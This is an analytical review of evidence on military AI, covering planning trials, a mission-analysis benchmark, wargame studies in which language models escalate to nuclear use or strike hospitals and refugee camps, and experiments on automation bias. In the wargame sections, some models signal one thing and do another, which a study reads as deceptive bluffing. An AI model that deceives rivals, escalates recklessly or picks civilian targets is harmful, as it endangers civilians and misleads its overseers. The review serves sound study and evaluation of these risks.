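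Ohlund himself gave most of the other caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had chosen problems outside the crews' normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material, including spreadsheets of missile and jammer performance, and people forgot or misremembered parts of it. The 48 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of what an experienced joint staff would score on familiar work. It may be a fair estimate of how a tired, junior crew copes with a surprise, which also happens in war. Software that retains all 20 pages has an advantage in that situation.

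Before the test, the winning company's own people reformatted the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its algorithm could use. A wartime headquarters would need someone to keep doing this as new and contradictory reports arrived.

The DASH-3 simulation largely left out weather, the source of Claude's example in DASH-2, and organisers added effects such as airfield closures by hand. DASH-3 is therefore weak evidence that developers had fixed that sort of error. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output, but a tool can also err by leaving out relevant facts such as cloud cover.

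Neither account of the trial explains what made a plan "viable and tactically valid", how many plans the judges scored, or whether they knew which came from software. The score also does not measure whether a plan would have succeeded against an enemy who reacted to it. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can execute. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who used the tools, called some of their products "about 80% solutions" and a good place to start.

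### The 2026 rounds

In a May 2026 trial called MASH, the Air Force linked three tools in a chain. The first recommended an action against a target, the second ranked the means of carrying it out, and the third added the supporting forces. Tools from different companies could fill each role, which helps the government avoid depending on one supplier. However, any mistake in the first tool's output is passed on to the second.

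One captain said in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that his team could finish five or six taskings in the time it had needed for one a week earlier, so the gain includes the effect of a week's practice. Throughout the trial, developers sat behind the operators and changed the software in response to their comments. This is a good way to improve a tool, but it also fits the tool to the people and problems used to judge it. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that analysis was still under way and that initial trends showed much faster decisions, but gave no figure for the quality of the plans.

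A further DASH round in July 2026 put a Space Force officer in charge of the crew and changed the rules of engagement during the scenario. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* includes no scores. In it, Ohlund said the trials were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, where planners have to weigh one loss against another. Such problems will be harder to score, but they are much closer to what commanders do.

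### Trials with Army and joint staffs

An Army staff works more slowly than air battle managers do, and mostly with documents rather than numbers. It begins with mission analysis, reading its orders and the intelligence to state the problem before anyone proposes a solution. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026) describes a trial of this work at the US Army Command and General Staff College. Fourteen students did the analysis in the usual way in about five hours, or roughly 70 hours of labour. Two others built AI agents on Palantir software, using models equivalent to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and finished in two hours, including an hour of setup, for a total of about four hours of labour.

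Weist and Kepley rated the AI briefing as 60 per cent equivalent to the students' version, or 90 per cent when they excluded the slides that depended on maps and diagrams, which the agents could not draw. They found the AI's mission statement clearer than the human one. Equivalence is an odd measure, because it penalises an analysis for being better than the students' as well as for being worse. The agents also left out the risk assessment. Weist and Kepley attribute this to a gap in the instructions, probably rightly, but a commander deciding how much danger to accept would have lacked the most important part of the briefing. They also acknowledge that a fluent briefing can hide conflicts of priority that fourteen people would have discovered by arguing.

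In 2024 and 2025 the Marine Corps Command and Staff College let a small number of student officers choose when to use a language model in four planning exercises. Chapa and Cantu (2025) report in *Human-Machine Planning* that the students used it most during mission analysis and less in later steps, and mainly for work outside their own specialities. An artillery officer was eager to consult it when he had to plan supplies, while students working in their own fields often found its answers redundant. This is sensible, since a novice gains most from basic knowledge, but it also means that the students relied on the model most where they were least able to notice its mistakes.

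The largest joint effort is Thunderforge, a Pentagon programme for the US commands in the Pacific and Europe. Its software is supposed to draft operations plans and orders and to wargame courses of action, according to DefenseScoop (2025). The main contractor, Scale AI, promotes the programme's results in an advertisement titled *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary, attributes the figure to independent testing in which planning teams finished mission analysis 36 per cent faster than control groups, with work of equal or better quality. It describes the tester only as a leading defence research organisation. Without the study, the figure remains a vendor's claim. It is at least believable, and it is much smaller than the Air Force's, perhaps because it measures a team's time on an entire job, including reading and discussion.

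### The Army War College exercises

The best-known warnings about these tools come from two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025, which Wilcox and Metcalf observed. Both exercises used Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran GPT-4o.

On 18 July, officers on a course for theatre army staffs played a game set in the Pacific. The organisers had discouraged one team from using the Donovan software at first, but the team asked it for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but did not account for limits on resources, and about thirty minutes into play the officers realised that it would not work. One of them still defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The software's first suggestion had anchored the team's thinking, and Wilcox and Metcalf believe the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

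The anecdote describes one team in one game, with no comparison group. Staffs also become attached to a colonel's bad plans, and the exercise can't show whether software makes this worse. Controlled experiments on automation bias are better evidence for that. Donovan's plan did fail in a way seen in the other trials. It omitted a limit, much as a DASH-2 tool had omitted the weather, and both results looked reasonable to anyone who did not check.

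In the other exercise, on 1 July, Army strategists in training had to propose American policy after a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation. None of the students considered Taiwan, and Donovan's output did not mention it either. The lead facilitator said that students had been forgetting Taiwan since it dropped out of the news.

### Whether language models can reason abductively

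Wilcox and Metcalf use the Taiwan episode to argue that models built on past patterns cannot handle situations without precedent because they lack abductive reasoning. They cite the historian Lawrence Freedman, who studied command decisions since the Korean War and found no meaningful pattern in them. They conclude that a machine built on patterns is unable, by design, to make such decisions.

Their definition of abduction is stricter than the usual one. Philosophers generally use the word for inferring the explanation that best accounts for the evidence, as when a mechanic hears a noise and suspects a bearing. Such an inference can draw on a great deal of precedent. Freedman's finding is also less decisive than it looks, because a particular decision may still have something in common with earlier ones even if no single pattern runs through decades of command decisions. Military colleges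 teach history because they assume that decisions do have such things in common.

The Taiwan episode is weak evidence under either definition. People have written about China and Taiwan for decades, so a model working purely from past patterns should easily have connected a Chinese cyber-attack with Taiwan. The students, who presumably can reason abductively, also missed the connection. A simpler explanation is that the software answered the question it was given, which didn't ask about Taiwan.

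*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test of newer models. Twenty models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, wrote mission analyses from the documents for ten invented crises. Another model marked the analyses against 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements written by experts. It agreed only moderately with four trained planners, about as well as they agreed with one another.

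The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the items right. Across the main group of sixteen models, briefs met 58 per cent of the requirements that a single document stated, 49 per cent of those that needed facts from several places, and 33 per cent of those that no document stated and a planner had to infer. In one scenario, the United States protects Cuban civilians while a plan for regime change awaits approval. Claude Opus 5 listed the regime's weaknesses and elsewhere called for publishing evidence of its killings, but never explained how protecting civilians would itself weaken the regime.

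The models met a third of the requirements that called for inference. They could not have memorised the answers, because the packets had never been public, but they may have met some of these requirements by following standard doctrine. The results suggest that current models can make some inferences of this kind but are unreliable at it. Raising the models' reasoning effort changed scores by at most 0.08, on a scale where a perfect brief scores 1, and in no consistent direction. Newer and larger models usually did better than older or smaller ones from the same family.

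About 60 per cent of the unmet requirements were omissions, and under 2 per cent involved incorrect or unsupported content. Omission also fits the Taiwan episode better than a missing ability does. The 3,000-word limit explains part of the omissions, since GPT-6 Astra scored about 0.08 higher without it. The briefs also contained about four serious missteps each, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

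No human staff wrote a brief for MA-Bench, so nobody knows whether a good staff would score 60 per cent or 95. Scale AI, which produced the benchmark, also sells planning software to the military, which is a reason to be cautious about its advertisements but less of a reason to doubt a test on which every model did rather badly. The benchmark can't settle Wilcox and Metcalf's worry that a model might fail unpredictably in a situation unlike anything in its training. It also gives no credit for an original insight, because experts can only write requirements for insights they have already had.

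### Which staff work to delegate

The trials support using software to generate options when people have already fixed the objective, the available forces and the rules, and when somebody has the time and knowledge to check the options. Matching weapons to targets and rerouting aircraft from a damaged base both meet these conditions. *Beyond Targeting*, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes two other uses that meet them: resupplying artillery units with ammunition, and speeding up the 72-hour cycle in which planners schedule air sorties. These are proposals rather than trial results, but a planner can check the output against stocks, distances and fuel.

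The evidence also gives decent support for letting language models write first drafts of staff documents, but the drafts are weakest where a commander most needs help. In MA-Bench, the models met 72 per cent of the requirements about constraints on the operation, which were mostly stated in the documents they were given. They met 38 per cent of those about when decisions would fall due and 31 per cent of those about what the commander still needed to find out. An officer who only corrects the draft will miss what it leaves out, so she has to read the orders herself, and preferably make her own list before reading the draft.

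Good scores on such tasks are weak evidence that a tool can run a campaign. In DASH, the organisers supplied the problem and scored each plan separately. In a campaign, twenty plans that are each sound may all rely on the same two tanker aircraft, and missiles fired early are unavailable later. The enemy also changes its methods. Early success may tempt a government to widen its aims, and the original aim may no longer be worth pursuing after early losses. A commander has to notice these changes and sometimes tell political leaders that the objective is wrong, whereas the DASH tools planned for the objective they were given. A trial of that ability would have to run long enough for early choices to restrict later ones, use opponents who adapt, and give credit for advising against the operation.

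## Language models in simulated crises and tests of the law of war

Unlike the staff trials, simulated crises include an opponent who reacts. Researchers write a scenario and give a language model the role of a country, a leader or an adviser. On each turn, the model reads what has happened, writes private reasoning and picks from a fixed list of actions, which may range from a trade agreement to a nuclear strike. The researchers score every action beforehand and usually hide the scores from the model. They repeat the exercise many times because language models generate text partly at random, so two runs from the same starting point can end differently. Then they count how often the models escalated or chose an unlawful action.

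A crisis has no set of correct answers to grade against, so these tests measure what models tend to do and give little evidence of whether it was wise. A high escalation score means that a model chose forceful actions, which are sometimes the right ones.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for this work. Eight invented countries, all played by the same model, interacted for 14 simulated days. They chose from 27 actions, scored from −2 for steps such as disarmament to 60 for a nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly over a run. In a scenario that began without conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26, and it used nuclear weapons in about one in 500 actions. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used them, but a version of GPT-4 without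 the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm did so about once in 14 actions. In some runs, the score also jumped by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no reliable pattern for predicting these jumps.

### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself. The models acted as leaders of two fictional superpowers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, one with more warheads and the other with a much larger army.

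On each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the rival's next move, and chose a public signal and an action. The signal and the action did not have to match. The 30 possible actions formed an escalation ladder from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities, an idea taken from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. Payne gave each rung a number, hidden from the models, such as 0 for returning to the starting positions, 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Moves at the nuclear level carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident, which pushed the action one to three rungs higher than the model had chosen. Only the side that had the accident was told about it.

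At least one side reached 450 or higher on the ladder in 95 per cent of the games. Claude did so in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Payne describes this as tactical nuclear use, but two of the rungs above 450 are only threats to attack cities, so 95 per cent is an upper limit on actual use. Nuclear use was probably still very common, since he mentions only three cases in which a model made such a threat before either side had used a nuclear weapon. All-out war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated its lesser nuclear moves.

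GPT-5.2 seemed to behave very differently under a deadline. In open-ended games, the median of the highest rungs it reached was 175, which meant moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and it lost all four games against other models. In games that ended after 12 to 20 turns, the median was 900, and it won six out of eight. Claude did better without a deadline, winning all six of its open-ended games against other models but only two of six with a deadline. Payne concludes that training had given GPT-5.2 a restraint that gave way when the alternative was certain defeat.

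However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, as Payne acknowledges. In one, the models read that success "requires decisive nuclear action", and in another that "all options must be considered". A model that escalates after reading this may be following its briefing rather than reacting to the deadline. Such wording can't explain every escalation, because GPT-5.2 also crossed the 450 line in a timed contest over mineral deposits whose briefing didn't mention nuclear weapons. To isolate the effect of a deadline, Payne would have to run the same crisis with and without one.

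The evidence on deception is also mixed. GPT-5.2's actions matched its signals 75 per cent of the time, Claude's 72 per cent and Gemini's 50 per cent. Claude's signals were reliable at low levels of conflict, but in the middle of the escalation ladder its actions went further than its signals 70 per cent of the time. Payne calls this a cunning strategy of building trust and then exploiting it. The pattern fits his description, but he overstates how spontaneous it was. Each model had to choose a signal and an action separately, and could see a record of whether its rival's actions had matched its signals, a design that invites bluffing.

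One of Payne's main examples is weaker still. In a game about regime survival, GPT-5.2 acted with restraint for 18 turns and then launched a nuclear campaign, described in its output as "strictly limited to military targets". An accident turned this into all-out war. Payne presents the attack as a surprise that exploited a reputation for restraint, but GPT-5.2's signal on that turn exactly matched the campaign it chose. His appendix is inconsistent about whether a rival could see a signal before moving. If the rival could not see it, a false signal could affect a model's reputation but could not mislead the rival about the current turn.

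In more than 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight concessions on the ladder. The mildest action they took was returning their forces to the starting positions, which they did 45 times. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves. Payne finds the absence of concessions "somewhat alarming", but the rules explain at least part of it. The side on the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap, and enough territory won the game. A real government can consider it a success to give up a province and avoid a nuclear war, but in this game the concession would only have put it behind.

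### Later tests of nuclear decisions

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, reduced the crisis to one decision. The model advises a nuclear-armed country whose opponent has no nuclear weapons and cannot retaliate. Nine rounds of escalation have already happened, and according to the prompt, the leadership expects to win. A nuclear launch wins at once. Touchent ran each version of the scenario 30 times on nine models. In English, GPT-5.2 launched every time, even when its country was far ahead and would have won anyway. Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 per cent of runs when its country was losing, but never when it was level or ahead.

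The language of the prompt strongly affected how often some models launched. When the two sides were evenly matched, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. Five of the nine models showed no such effect, mostly because they launched almost every time in any language. Touchent suggests the difference arises because Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells more on their victims. This is plausible, but he could not inspect the training data.

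A follow-up experiment, in which Sonnet's country was well ahead, shows that poor translation cannot be the whole cause. The prompt stayed in English, and Sonnet launched in 37 per cent of runs when told to reason in Japanese, 93 per cent when told to reason in English, and 40 per cent when given no instruction about language. An officer writing a prompt would have no reason to expect that an instruction to reason in English, which the model would presumably have done anyway, would more than double the launch rate.

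The largest recent test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), uses separate multiple-choice questions instead of a game. It has 151 scenarios, about half on crises and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Varying the wording and the country the decision-maker represents produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force.

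Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together ranged from 8 per cent of answers for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

When the models were asked the same crisis question five times, with only the order of the options changed, they gave the same answer every time for just 43 per cent of prompts. On 24 per cent of prompts, a model chose nuclear threats or strikes in some of its five answers but not in others. Two officers could therefore ask the same question and only one of them get a recommendation to threaten nuclear war. A consistent model isn't necessarily cautious. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models in crises and also the most likely to choose nuclear use.

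Changing the country a model advised had a larger effect than changing the wording. Averaged over all models, the rate of nuclear threats and use was 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues rightly refuse to call this bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines and some, such as Pakistan, do threaten early use. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the option of a nuclear strike raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points, and the increase was significant for only three models. A model's behaviour in a crisis also predicted its other answers poorly. Claude was among the least forceful in crises but turned down arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven models.

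Payne's 95 per cent is the share of games in which either side used nuclear weapons at least once, while the 2 per cent that Jensen and colleagues found is a share of individual answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices, so if each choice carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include it. Payne's games also had a winner, a hostile opponent and some very heated briefings, which probably account for much of the remaining gap. The rate per answer is more relevant to an adviser whom a commander consults once, and the rate per game to an agent that acts repeatedly without approval.

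### Choosing civilian targets

The same method can test whether models comply with the law of war. The principle of distinction requires attackers to distinguish civilians and civilian objects from military objectives and to attack only military objectives. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) adapted Rivera and colleagues' software to count violations. Six invented countries, again all played by one model, fight an air war over 14 turns. Each country may take up to three actions per turn from a list of 30. Half of these are strikes, five each on military targets, dual-use targets (such as bridges and power stations, which serve both civilians and armed forces) and civilian targets (including a hospital and a refugee camp).

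Drinkall measured legal risk by counting the civilian and dual-use strikes in each run. To measure what he calls moral risk, he assigned each type of target an expected number of civilian casualties, averaged from three real attacks on such targets, such as 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital. He then calculated the average for the strikes a model chose and found the strike with the highest expected casualties in each run. These figures are useful for comparing models but do not predict casualties, since three past attacks on hospitals, for example, can't represent all hospitals at all times of day.

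He ran GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 thirty times each, with the crisis set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

| Model | Runs with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run (95% confidence interval) | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 20 of 30 | 3.47 (2.03 to 4.91) | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about 10 of 30 | 1.50 (0.41 to 2.59) | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 5 of 30 | 0.90 (0.11 to 1.69) | 14.77 |

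A run could contain up to 252 actions by the six countries together, so civilian strikes were a small share of the total even for Llama. Gemini's average implies 27 civilian strikes, all in five of its 30 runs, or about five in each. Llama's affected runs also contained about five on average. The models therefore differed mainly in how many of their runs included civilian strikes, and much less in the number of strikes in those runs. Someone who ran Gemini only three times would have had a better than even chance of seeing no civilian strikes.

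The confidence intervals are wide because of this bunching. For the number of civilian strikes, only the difference between Llama and Gemini is statistically reliable. The region had little effect on that number.

The strikes also became more harmful as the war went on. Expected casualties per dual-use or civilian strike averaged 16.5 in the first four turns and 27.7 in the last five. Each kind of target had a fixed casualty value, so the average rose because the models shifted towards targets where more civilians would be hurt. They may have been retaliating, since each country learned what the others had done, but the study does not separate retaliation from a general drift towards more harmful targets.

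The number of dual-use strikes is weak evidence of whether the models obeyed the law. Whether an attack on a railway station is lawful depends on how the enemy is using the station, what advantage the attack offers and what harm to civilians the attacker expects. The simulation provides too little of this information to judge. Strikes on a refugee camp or a hospital are much clearer violations. Drinkall argues that tests of this kind let researchers find problems they would miss if they simply gave a model an openly unlawful order to see whether it refused. That is reasonable, because nobody ordered these models to bomb a hospital and some of them still chose civilian targets.

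The benchmark only measures whether a model will attack something that the list it is given describes as civilian. In a real headquarters, software is more likely to make the mistake of labeling a civilian building as military. A model that never picks the hospital from a list could still make that mistake. Drinkall also points out that a list in which half the options are strikes may encourage aggression, and that he has no human results for comparison.

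### Comparison with human players

Very few of these studies have people play the same game as the models. The main exception is *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), which recruited 214 national security experts to play in 48 teams. The teams advised the American president during a confrontation between a US carrier group and Chinese maritime militia boats near Taiwan. They set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then responded after it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately, each simulating whole teams of experts.

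This study's results are less one-sided than Payne suggests in citing it as finding that models were "significantly more aggressive" than people. On the first move, all three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon choose targets automatically. The second move showed no clear pattern. Out of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. Some of the apparent matches may be differences too small to detect with only 48 human teams.

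The models were worse at imitating particular people. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the simulated teams' choices, and their discussions had what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". This is a problem for planning software that wargames a course of action against a simulated enemy. If the software plays a reckless commander and a cautious one in the same way, a plan can pass the wargame without being tested against the kind of enemy it was meant for. Newer models may do this better. Payne's models, from different developers, behaved differently from one another, but that doesn't show that a single model can play a chosen character.

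The other studies are hard to interpret because they lack human results for comparison. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), in which eight models bargain over Greenland, proposes having policy students or experts play with the same role descriptions and list of actions. Experts who had read Payne's briefings and been told to win might also have used nuclear weapons more often than history suggests.

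### How much depends on the test

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these tests, and its tendency to use nuclear weapons varied too much between them to be summarised in a single number. It was mostly restrained in Payne's open-ended games, launched every time in Touchent's English scenarios, and chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues.

One explanation is that models treat the exercise as a game. Touchent found that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when he asked directly whether to launch, so he presented the decision as a move in an academic game. He therefore measured how models play when told to win. Rivera and colleagues instead told the models that their actions would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation. The models still escalated, though they may have recognised the scenario as fictional because the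 countries were named after colours. This possibility is a good reason not to read the results as forecasts of what a model would advise in a real nuclear crisis. It matters less where staffs use models to play wargames, because there the exercise really is a game and officers may carry its lessons into their plans.

Another objection is that better prompts and settings would solve the problem. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the experiment by Rivera and colleagues with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random the output is, cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Asking the model to write privately about ways to de-escalate before it acted cut the score by 57 per cent, and the model no longer launched nuclear attacks. They conclude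 that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature.

Their experiment shows that a model's tendency to escalate can be changed with almost no effort. But they tested one model in one scenario, with ten runs for each setting. They did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave way to every demand would also score well. If adding fifty words can make a model much calmer, different wording can probably make it more aggressive, and the person who writes it may not realise this. The instruction to reason in English made the model more aggressive even though it did not mention war. Lowering the temperature makes answers more consistent without improving them.

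Models also change within months, so a rate of escalation from any of these papers is out of date for a buyer almost as soon as it appears. Newer versions have replaced the models Drinkall tested, and GPT-5.2 is no longer OpenAI's latest. Successive versions can't be compared across these studies, because each faced a different test. Claude Sonnet 4 regularly crossed Payne's nuclear line, Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use in the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, and Sonnet 4.6 launched in most of Touchent's English runs, but nobody can tell how much of this variation is due to the model.

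Later studies have reproduced the instability more consistently than the rates. Rivera and colleagues saw sudden jumps between turns in 2024, and two years later much newer models still gave different answers to identical questions. In every study that varied the framing, the choices of at least some models shifted, by anywhere from a few percentage points to more than seventy. Staff at a headquarters that uses such a model can ask the same question several times, change details that should not matter, and treat disagreement between the answers as a warning, even if they do not know which answer is right.

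These results don't measure how likely a fielded system is to start or widen a war. A fielded system has its own instructions, documents and tools, and Jensen and colleagues say that each configuration needs its own tests. It also has people around it, whereas in most of these simulations the model's choice took effect immediately, with no lawyer, staff officer or commander who could reject it. The results therefore apply more directly to agents that act without approval than to software that advises.

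When software only advises, the outcome depends on how people respond to a bad recommendation. An experienced staff might dismiss a proposal to threaten nuclear war, or the proposal might make a conventional strike look moderate by comparison. Lamparth and colleagues had experts and models play separately, so their study doesn't show which is more likely. A better test would be to give the same crisis to expert teams with and without a model's advice, include some plainly too aggressive advice, and record how often it changed the teams' decisions.

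## Experiments on people who check AI recommendations

Several experiments have used roughly this design for smaller decisions, such as whether an aircraft is friendly or whether to approve a single strike. Researchers give people advice, some of it deliberately wrong, and record how they respond. The results help show how much protection armed forces get from requiring a person to approve each action.

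A person who checks AI recommendations can trust the machine too much or too little. Automation bias leads people to act on bad advice (errors of commission) or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alert (errors of omission). Algorithm aversion is the unwarranted rejection of good advice. Patriot missile crews relied on a faulty automated identification when they shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the opposite mistake by the crew of the USS Vincennes, who shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting correct output from the ship's combat system.

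### The arithmetic of review

If a system makes N recommendations with an error rate e, and reviewers catch a share d of the errors, then N × e × (1 − d) errors get through. For example, 1,000 recommendations with a 5 per cent error rate include 50 bad ones. Reviewers who catch 30 per cent of them let 35 through, and reviewers who catch 80 per cent let 10 through.

Reviewers also refuse a share r of the good recommendations, which amounts to N × (1 − e) × r wrong refusals. Suppose closer scrutiny raises d from 30 to 80 per cent but also raises r from 2 to 10 per cent. It stops 25 more errors and refuses 76 more good recommendations, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong approval does more than about three times as much harm as a wrong refusal. That is very likely true of a strike on an apartment building that could wait until tomorrow, but it is much less clear when a missile is forty seconds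 from a ship.

AI can increase the number of targets that people have to check. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) imagines a human staff that finds 100 targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. If 5 per cent of the targets are wrong and reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors in both cases, they would approve one bad target a year from the staff and about 180 from the AI system.

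How often operators overrule a system is a poor measure of d. In the example, reviewers who overrule 20 of 1,000 recommendations have caught at most 20 of the 50 errors. If the error rate were 1 per cent, the same 20 refusals could include all 10 errors. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which recommendations were wrong, as researchers do in an experiment.

### Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft test

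*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest of these experiments, a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had either 7 or 10 seconds to look. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. In some rounds its source had been extensively tested and trained, and in others it was still undergoing testing and training.

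Horowitz and Kahn mainly measured how often people switched their answers, and compared this with an index of their knowledge of, familiarity with and experience using AI. After AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people at the bottom of the index, rose to 25 per cent in the middle and fell to 16 per cent at the top. They liken this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

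The curve is plausible, but the estimate for experts depends on very few people. Three quarters of the respondents scored below about 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1, and only 25 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

Switching is also an imperfect measure of bias, because people who switch after good advice are using the aid properly. On average, respondents got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing between two answers. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to a system described as extensively tested. A smaller analysis in the appendix separates helpful switches from harmful ones. Among people who did poorly in practice, those who knew least about AI improved their answers in about half of these switches, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those who knew most. This is better evidence that knowledge of AI helps, though it doesn't show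 that teaching people about AI would have the same effect.

### The West Point comparison

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could work out the answer from the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9 per cent. These figures include trials in which the advice was right. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, AI background and practice scores, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

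Even the higher rates understate how often the AI's errors went uncorrected, because people who had already chosen the wrong answer had no need to switch when the AI gave the same one. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right and civilians 52 per cent. If their unaided accuracy was similar in the test, wrong advice was followed by a wrong final answer about 31 per cent of the time for cadets and 66 per cent for civilians, which puts d in the formula at about 69 per cent for cadets and 34 per cent for civilians. The true values of d were probably lower, since the practice rounds had no time limit and hid nothing. On this estimate, the cadets did better mostly because they were better at recognising aircraft, and only partly because they resisted bad advice.

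Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The figure can't support that conclusion because it appears to count everyone who kept their answer when the advice was right, including people who had agreed with it from the start. The study reports 516 trials for the cadets, close to the 524 expected from the design if the count included every easier round with AI advice, whether or not the cadet disagreed.

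Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the aid was described as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust. In the experiment, however, the "extensively tested" aid was wrong as often as the other one, so the cadets were trusting a label that was unrelated to the aid's accuracy. In a real unit, whether such trust is justified depends on how well the aid has been tested.

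The researchers suggest that military education explains the cadets' results but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were all American, volunteered in return for a small course bonus, and took the test three years after the civilians, by which time AI was much more familiar.

### Rejecting good advice

In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, a study involving the UK's defence laboratory, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) measured how often people follow wrong advice and reject good advice. They asked 295 civilians whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated, and gave them guidance that was wrong for half of the faces. People with AI guidance agreed with it, on average, on 30.5 of the 40 faces where it was right and 17.9 of the 40 where it was wrong, so they rejected 24 per cent of the good advice and 55 per cent of the wrong advice.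 People with guidance from humans did about the same, and neither group was more accurate than people in an earlier study who had no guidance.

At those rates, a reviewer checking the 1,000 recommendations in the example would let 22 errors through and refuse about 226 good recommendations. With no reviewer, 50 decisions would be wrong. People would probably trust a system more if it were right 95 per cent of the time, so this is not a forecast. But a reviewer who knows less than the system can make the overall result worse, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much worse a wrong strike is than a missed one.

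Soldiers may be more sceptical of AI than civilians. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky report two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI targeting system. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky adds that the soldiers approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human analysts than when it came from software, and that the researchers found no automation bias.

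This evidence is valuable because the participants were military and the task was close to real targeting. It contradicts the common assumption that soldiers automatically defer to a machine. But a difference in approval rates doesn't show how many errors the reviewers would have caught. If soldiers approved 80 per cent of the human recommendations and 70 per cent of the software's, they would be less willing to trust the software but could still approve most of its mistakes.

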